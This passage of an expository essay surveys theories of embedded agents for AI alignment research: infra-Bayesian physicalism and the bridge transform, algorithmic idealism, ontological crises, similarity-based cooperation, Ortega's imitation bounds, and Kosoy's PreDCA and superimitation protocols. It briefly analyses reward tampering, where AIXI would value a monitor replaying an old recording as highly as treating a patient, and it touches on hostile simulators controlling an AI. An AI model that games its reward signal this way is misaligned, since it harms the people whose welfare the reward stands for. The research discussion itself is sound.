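Kosoy later devised the conservative bridge transform. It starts from the distributions the original transform allows and keeps those that leave as many outputs open as possible. A further step adds whatever the result needs to pass the test of changing outputs. In the lamp example, the probability that the program isn't running is now exactly 0.3, whereas the original transform allowed anything from 0 to 0.3. An agent that wants to prevent the simulated suffering expects a loss of 0.7 in this world and 0 in a world where the program doesn't affect the lamp, so it prefers the second world. The agent no longer has to obey the monotonicity principle.

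In return, the conservative transform loses a natural property of the original, that learning a fact never makes possible something the agent had ruled out. Suppose the physical universe has only one possible state and the agent has no idea what a program returns. The conservative transform then implies that the world doesn't run the program, because nothing physical depends on its output. If the agent learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the world does run it. The original transform avoids this because it never rules out that a program is running.

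Neither version has a developed theory of learning. Kosoy described some simple guarantees for the original. For example, if a harmless experiment reveals which universe the agent is in, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. But she and Appel did not prove them, and finding proper guarantees remains the main open task.

The most detailed test so far concerns quantum mechanics, where physicists disagree about what exists between measurements. Kosoy told Filan that she expected a single-world account, in which several copies of an observer would appear only in odd experiments on oneself. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* works out such an account for a simple agent with a policy and a memory tape. Quantum theory fixes the probabilities for each measurable quantity separately, and the agent assumes nothing about how the quantities are correlated.

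The exact claims are false. The chance that the world doesn't run the agent on a given history can differ from the standard prediction, and the world can run the agent on two incompatible histories. A weaker result holds for sets of histories. If the standard theory makes a set very unlikely, the agent can assign a probability close to one that the world runs it on none of those histories. If the standard theory makes the set very likely, that probability is close to zero. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the result as a form of the many-worlds interpretation, and questions whether the bridge transform should allow every possible change of outputs. Several of the proofs use the monotonicity principle, so they may not carry over to the conservative transform.

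### Starting from the first person

In *Algorithmic Idealism*, the physicist Markus Müller (2026) imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and simulate it after death. The patient asks, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor replies that the facts are already clear, since there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a simulation later. Asking the simulated person wouldn't settle the question either, because they would claim to have woken up in any case. Müller concludes that a complete account of the physical world can leave an agent with no answer about what to expect next.

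He proposes to treat that question as basic, and gives two postulates. The first is that an agent at any moment is a "self state", an abstract pattern such as the information in a brain, and everything there is to say about the agent at that moment follows from this pattern. The second is that the pattern changes at random, with the probabilities that a universal method of induction would assign.

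In the simplest version, which Müller calls the bit model, a self state is a finite string of bits. Each new state adds one bit, whose probability comes from Solomonoff's mixture, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. AIXI uses a universal mixture to form beliefs about an unknown world, whereas in the bit model the mixture is the law that governs what happens to the agent.

The postulates don't include an external world, but Müller proved for the bit model that an agent will typically seem to live in one. This is roughly because drawing each bit from a mixture's current predictions is statistically equivalent to choosing one hypothesis at the start, according to its weight, and following it forever. Simple hypotheses have the most weight, so in the long run the agent's experience looks like the output of a fairly simple random process. Ortega treated a similar effect as a defect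 in agents that update on their own sampled actions, while Müller uses it to explain why there seem to be laws of nature.

Müller's theory implies that an agent should expect ordinary life to go on, even if Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber brains that evolved on planets. Boltzmann brains have false memories of an ordinary life, and random fluctuations would occasionally produce them in a large enough universe. If they were the majority, an agent that took itself to be one particular brain might conclude that it was probably a fluctuation and about to see chaos. Müller instead identifies the agent with the pattern these brains share, and argues that what comes next depends only on that pattern. Induction then favours an orderly continuation.

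Kosoy also denies that the number of copies matters, but the two theories differ on what happens when a simulation stops. For a selfish physicalist agent, the shutdown is a loss if nothing else in the universe runs the agent's program. According to Müller, shutting down a simulation does not in general end the lives of the beings in it, because their next self state never depended on the computer running it.

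Müller acknowledges a defect in the bit model. A string that only grows never loses information, so every self state contains a perfect record of the agent's past. He is looking for a model that allows forgetting but keeps the theorem about an apparent world. The theory also doesn't tell an agent how to plan, because it has no place for choosing actions, which he regards as a high-level notion that needn't appear in basic laws. The proof that a simple world emerges supports the idea, but the predictions that distinguish it from ordinary physics concern experiences such as the patient's, which nobody else can check.

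### What each view privileges

| View | What it takes as basic | What connects agent and world | What it privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI and joint models | the history of one agent | a bridge rule hidden in each hypothesis | the agent's actions and percepts |
| Hutter's complete theories | a universe and an observer in it | a separate program that extracts the observations | laws and addresses with short descriptions |
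| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | computations and physical states | a search for the agent's source code | computations, whatever they run on |
| Algorithmic idealism | a momentary self state | nothing, since the world is only apparent | the first-person state and the rule of induction |

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to give no observer a special position, but Kosoy and Appel themselves ask whether it succeeds. Which programs count as running depends on the hypothesis, and a hypothesis expresses some agent's beliefs. If an agent is certain of a mathematical fact, the bridge transform treats that fact as part of the physical world. Kosoy and Appel answer that an agent who has learned the fact has stored it in memory, so by then it really is part of the physical world. They consider this a possible sense in which the result is objective and leave the question open.

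The choice of starting point affects whether two agents can expect to agree. Two dualistic agents in the same universe start with different priors, because each agent's prior concerns only its own percepts. One might conclude that it lives in a simulation while the other does not. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, because they could start from the same hypotheses about the same computations, but she has not proved it. In algorithmic idealism, agents do not in general share a world. Müller treats the objective reality they seem to have in common as a statistical approximation that can fail in exotic cases.

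## What standing do humans and other agents have?

AIXI's hypotheses do not single out people. A program that predicts a hospital robot's percepts may simulate a doctor and a patient, but AIXI's planning formula uses only the program's output. The doctor and the patient affect AIXI's choices only through the observations and rewards that reach the robot. A joint model also outputs the agent's own actions, but it still does not single out anyone else. Oesterheld (2016) points out that models with a separate agent and environment do not settle which objects in a physical world matter ethically or what those objects' utility functions are.

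A designer who wants AIXI to keep a patient healthy has to turn that goal into a reward, for instance by using a heart monitor that gives a reward of 1 whenever the pulse is normal. Suppose AIXI can either treat the patient or make the monitor replay an old recording, and would receive the same percepts either way. It would value the two options equally, however well it understood the difference. The designer could instead state the goal in terms of the patient, but that requires a model that contains patients.

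### Goals whose terms disappear

An agent may replace that model as it learns. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is easy to state while the agent's model contains atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, and the model may not include them. The agent then cannot evaluate any plan until it has translated its goal into the new model's terms, a situation de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. Goals about people are at least as vulnerable to this problem, since no theory in physics has a term for a person.

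AIXI never faces this crisis because its goal refers only to rewards, and the set of possible percepts stays the same whatever the agent learns. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the external system that produces it.

He proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states, and both use the same actions and observations. Let $T_0^x$ hold the old model's probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and $A_0$ its probabilities of each observation in each state. $T_1^x$ and $A_1$ do the same for the new model. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones, and a map $\psi$ back, such that

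$$\psi\,T_0^x\,\phi\approx T_1^x,\qquad A_0\,\phi\approx A_1$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If we translate a new state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts. The utility of a new state is then the utility of the old state it maps to, or an average if the map is uncertain.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, a simple search program mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and mapped the new middle square to each of the two old inner squares with probability about one half. The translated goal gives the right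 end a utility of 1 and every other square 0, as one would hope.

If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would give that square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. Nothing in the old goal could show whether this is right. A better model of people would raise many such cases, such as a coma patient or a simulated brain. The map also compares only what the two models predict about the agent's own actions and observations. If a person and an imitation responded identically to everything the agent could do, the map would have no basis for valuing them differently, so the heart monitor problem would partly return.

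De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover agents whose sensors change. He suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values, since they go through ontological crises too.

### Agents that share information

People could also matter to an agent without appearing in its goal, if its own choices told it something about theirs. Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection by the mutual information between the agent's policy $\pi$ and its environment $\nu$, which is the average coupling across the prior:

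$$I=\sum_{\pi,\nu}w(\nu^\pi)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu^\pi)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

The mutual information between an agent's policy and its environment is zero if the agent weighs policies and environments independently, and one bit for the universes Zero and One. Under a Solomonoff prior over universes it is always positive, because the prior gives more weight to universes in which agents share code. This holds even though nobody told the agent that others resemble it.

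Earlier work on cooperation between similar agents often assumed that the agents could read each other's source code, or gave them a single number for how similar they were. In this framework, an agent estimates similarity using the same joint model it uses to predict everything else, and it can revise that estimate with experience.

Similarity also changes what counts as a stable outcome of a game. The definition of a Nash equilibrium holds the other players' strategies fixed. But an agent that treats its own action as evidence about the other players expects different behavior from them when it considers a different action. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define two other equilibria, building on Kalai and Lehrer's work and on the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's "dependency equilibria".

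In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about itself and about how its behaviour correlates with others'. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents' behaviour is optimal and stable given the actual similarities between them.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents come to play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which no agent expects to gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy. Convergence to an embedded equilibrium needs additional conditions, because agents can correctly predict what happens and still be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. For example, the twins who defect forever in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are in a subjective embedded equilibrium, since each predicts the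 other correctly and does the best it can by its own beliefs. But neither accounts for how similar they are. If one reasoned its way to cooperation, so would the other, and both would do better.

### Are people similar enough?

A person who shares information with an agent may still not benefit from this, because mutual information measures dependence, and two actions can be dependent without matching. Suppose an agent splits its weight equally between a universe in which it cooperates and a person defects and one in which it defects and the person cooperates. The mutual information between their actions is one bit, the same as between Zero and One. But here cooperating is evidence that the person will defect, so the agent should defect.

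The shared information may also have nothing to do with the decision. An AI and a person might both contain a procedure for adding numbers or for recognizing edges in an image. A description of the universe is shorter if it includes the procedure only once, so the coupling rises, but the AI learns little from this about whether the person will keep a promise. With the payoffs used for the twins, the AI should cooperate only if the person matches its move more than three times in four. If the person matches it 60% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.8.

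An AI that learned from human writing shares some of its origin with people, so it might pass the threshold in some situations where an AI built from scratch would not. But an AI that can copy itself and never gets ill may face few choices that resemble a person's.

The person must also be able to do something that affects the AI's reward. If an AI alone decides how much electricity to leave for a town and the residents can do nothing in return, its choice is no evidence of how they will affect its reward. The AI could still be generous if it took its choice as evidence of how some stronger agent would treat it. Similarity makes other agents predictable and sometimes worth cooperating with, but in either case the AI cooperates for the sake of its own reward, and similarity does not make the other agents' welfare part of its goal.

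### What the world would have done

In Ortega's model, other people matter as a source of behaviour to imitate. A rule called the gate determines whether the agent or the world writes next in their shared stream of symbols. Suppose the stream consists of medical scans, each followed by a diagnosis, and a coin toss determines who writes each diagnosis. On heads, a radiologist, who is part of the world, writes it, and on tails the agent must.

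When the radiologist writes, the agent observes the diagnosis, which Ortega calls a third-party action, and learns from it. When the agent writes, Ortega compares its diagnosis with a counterfactual action, which is what the world's program would have written at the same point in the history. He defines this action by branching off from the actual history and letting the program continue until the gate would have ended the diagnosis. Nobody observes this branch, but the program determines its probabilities.

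The agent chooses its diagnosis by sampling from its own prediction of what belongs in that place, and it updates its weights only on what the world writes. Let $\mu$ be the world's program and $w_\mu$ its prior weight. Let $D_t$ be the divergence, measured in natural-log units, between the world's probabilities for the next diagnosis and the agent's. If $\rho$ is the chance that the agent has to write, and $\rho/(1-\rho)$ never exceeds $r$, then

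$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[D_t]\;\le\; r\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

where the sum covers every diagnosis the agent ever writes.

The mixture's total prediction loss on everything the world writes exceeds the true program's by at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. This bound covers the radiologist's diagnoses, which are part of what the world writes. It extends to the agent's own diagnoses because, just before the coin toss, the agent's expected error is the same whether it or the radiologist is about to write. The expected total error on the agent's diagnoses is therefore at most $r$ times the total on the radiologist's.

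For example, suppose a program of 1,000 bits describes the whole world, including the scans and a radiologist who always gives the same diagnosis for the same scan. With a fair coin, the expected number of diagnoses on which the agent ever differs from the radiologist is at most 693. If the agent writes nine diagnoses in ten, $r$ is 9 and the limit rises to about 6,240. A realistic world would need a far longer program. The limit doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen or how much harm each one does.

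If the agent wrote every diagnosis, $r$ would be infinite and the guarantee would no longer hold. The agent does not learn from its own actions, so it would have no evidence about which diagnosis to write. Occasional demonstrations aren't enough either if they aren't chosen at random. If the radiologist worked out each diagnosis first and wrote it down only when it was "healthy", the agent would learn to write "healthy" every time.

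The guarantee can also fail if the agent can tell in advance that it will have to act. For example, if the radiologist works only by day and the agent only by night, a program that gives correct diagnoses by day and random ones by night fits all the evidence. Ortega's theorem still allows the odds of the toss to depend on what the agent can see, as long as every diagnosis has some chance of coming from the world and $r$ stays finite.

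Ortega shows that an agent in a protocol of this kind can learn any computable rule for responding to prompts. Every prompt keeps coming back and new ones keep appearing, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing answers. The rule can also differ between contexts. The agent might follow a written constitution in one, weigh several objectives in another, and follow norms about when to apologize in a third. Ortega calls this "preference pluralism", since the agent learns each way of choosing as another pattern.

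The guarantee concerns imitation of the world's output, not the pursuit of anyone's goals. If a radiologist misses one tumour in twenty at random, a successful imitator will miss tumours at the same rate, because the misses are part of the target behaviour. Ortega states that the results are not safety guarantees, because they limit how far the agent departs from its target but not what happens when it acts. The designer decides which places in the stream call for an action, and the agent learns to imitate whatever would have written there. The theorem holds for any such source, including a liar or a thermostat.

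### Looking for the AI's creator

Kosoy's alignment protocol PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance") has an AI infer what people want from their behaviour and then pursue that goal by whatever means the AI finds best. The protocol depends on infra-Bayesian physicalism, but *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) explains the protocol without that theory's mathematics. The AI first uses the bridge transform to determine which programs each hypothetical world runs.

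It then has to decide which of these programs are agents and what they want. A program scores well on a possible goal if few other policies would achieve that goal equally well and the goal is simple to state. If $P$ is the probability that a random policy does at least as well, the score for goal $U$ is

$$\log_2\frac1P-K(U)$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $U$. The second term rules out contrived goals.

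In Soto's example, Alice picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. Suppose the basket holds sixteen kinds of produce, and only these four are red. Four random picks would all be red with probability 1/256, so the goal "pick red things" gets 8 bits. If stating that goal takes 5 bits, its score is 8 − 5 = 3. The goal "pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" gets 16 bits, but listing four items out of sixteen also takes 16 bits, so its score is at most zero.

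To find its creator, the AI looks for precursors, agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The person who switched it on is a precursor, but so are that person's cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and distant aliens, if they could have invaded Earth. The AI narrows these down by checking which agents could affect it most directly and comparing them with a rough model of human psychology. It infers the chosen person's goals only from what they did before the AI existed, so it gains nothing by changing those goals afterwards.

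The AI infers the goal from its model of the world, so there is no reward channel to tamper with. Identifying precursors also helps defend against hypotheses in which distant beings simulate the AI to control it. These simulators could have prevented the AI from existing, so they are precursors too. If the AI recognizes them as neither human nor harmless, it discards the hypothesis. In a later comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called PreDCA the most promising approach to alignment she knew of.

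### From precursors to users

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes a revised protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, which she later renamed Computational Superimitation. "Superimitation" means pursuing another agent's goals better than that agent does, whereas Ortega's agent only tries to match the behaviour it sees. For each hypothesis about the world, the revised protocol does the following:

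1. It identifies all the agents.
2. It picks out the user, and discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or several.
3. It infers the user's utility function.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, evaluating outcomes under each hypothesis by the utility function of the user in that hypothesis. In a more elaborate version, the AI also infers what each possible user believed at the start, and uses a standard method from bargaining theory to find a compromise between them.

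The revised protocol identifies the user by position. Suppose the AI is switched on in a room where a person can read everything it writes and it can watch the person through a camera. During this period, the AI and the person quickly and directly affect what each other sees, and no other agent has this relationship with the AI. Kosoy adds that the room must contain no other agents, or the result could resemble *The Fly*, in which an insect gets into a machine built for one man.

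A common objection is that people are too inconsistent to have a utility function. Kosoy replies that the Sun doesn't have an exact centre of mass either, since it has no sharp edge, yet astronomers use the concept without trouble. She also argues that calling an AI "aligned" already assumes that people have values it can align with. These arguments support using a utility function as a starting approximation, but they don't establish which one the AI would find in an actual person.

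Even perfectly rational behaviour doesn't determine a unique goal. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI behaves the same way for two utility functions, the functions are essentially equivalent. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader suggested changing the utility of situations that the agent's policy never leads to, and Kosoy agreed that this refuted the conjecture as stated, though other versions may still be true. A person who has always avoided some outcome may likewise reveal very little about how bad they consider it.

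Superimitation also involves a tension between inferring an agent's goal and improving on its behavior. An observer can infer the goal precisely only if the agent pursues it almost perfectly, which leaves little to improve. If the agent makes many mistakes, the AI may optimize a misreading of its goal. Kosoy suggests that the AI's advantage should come mainly from faster or more powerful computation.

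### Objections to the search

In *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, Soto argues that the protocol detects programs whose results the world contains information about, including some that nobody runs. For example, one program might search for a contradiction in a mathematical system while another searches for a proof that the system has none. If one succeeds, the other must fail. Even if the world runs only the first program, supposing a different result for the second changes what the first one does, and so changes the world. The protocol would therefore detect the second program too, and an agent detector built on it could detect people who don't exist.

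Soto also doubts that a rough model of human psychology would keep out hostile simulators, because they can resemble people as closely as the AI's search over hypotheses permits. That search must cover an enormous number of hypotheses to include the true one, and Soto thinks the main danger may still come from the search. He objected to the monotonicity principle as well, which Kosoy's conservative bridge transform has since made unnecessary.

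Another worry is that the AI would make one person's values permanent. Soto expects the user to want future generations to decide many things for themselves, so the result need not be narrow. But the AI would infer those values from messy behaviour, and it might mistake the habits of one civilization for what people care about most.

Kosoy's own standard is that the AI should maximize the user's expected utility according to the user's beliefs. An AI that starts with those beliefs and sees more evidence will still make better decisions than the user would. The standard requires the AI and the user to draw similar conclusions from the same evidence.

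Kosoy hopes to derive this from her conjecture that physicalist agents in the same world come to agree. If someone simulates the AI's surroundings in enough detail to fool it, and the AI is watching the user closely, the simulation must contain the user too. A physicalist user would then take the simulation as seriously as the AI does. The argument could fail if a crude copy of the user were enough to fool the AI. It is also unclear whether people reason as physicalists.

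### Who marks out the human?

| Approach | What marks out the human | What the agent takes from the human |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with human-controlled rewards | the designer's wiring of the reward channel | rewards |
| Agents with a simplicity prior over universes | the prior, according to similarity | evidence about the human's actions |
| Ortega's imitator | the designer's choice of places for an action | behaviour |
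| PreDCA and its successors | a definition of an agent, plus the user's relation to the AI | goals |

When a doctor works with an AI to treat an unconscious patient, all four approaches give the patient at most indirect standing. With AIXI, the patient matters only to the extent that the monitor or the person controlling the rewards responds to the patient's condition. Under a simplicity prior, the AI's action can't be evidence about what the patient does, because the patient does nothing. Ortega's imitator treats the patient as the doctor would, even where the doctor is careless. Under Kosoy's revised protocol, the doctor is the user, and the patient's recovery matters as much as the doctor wants it to.

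A designer could give several people a say, and Soto notes that PreDCA could combine the goals of many humans. The designer would then have to decide whom to include and how much weight to give each person. A definition of agency can be used to identify candidates without naming anyone, but a cat would also fit the definition.

Kosoy has considered a version that keeps AIXI's dualism but in which the human, not the AI, has the privileged position. If people turn out not to reason as physicalists, the AI could use hypotheses that describe the world in terms of the user's actions and percepts instead of its own. She calls this a "transcartesian" agent.
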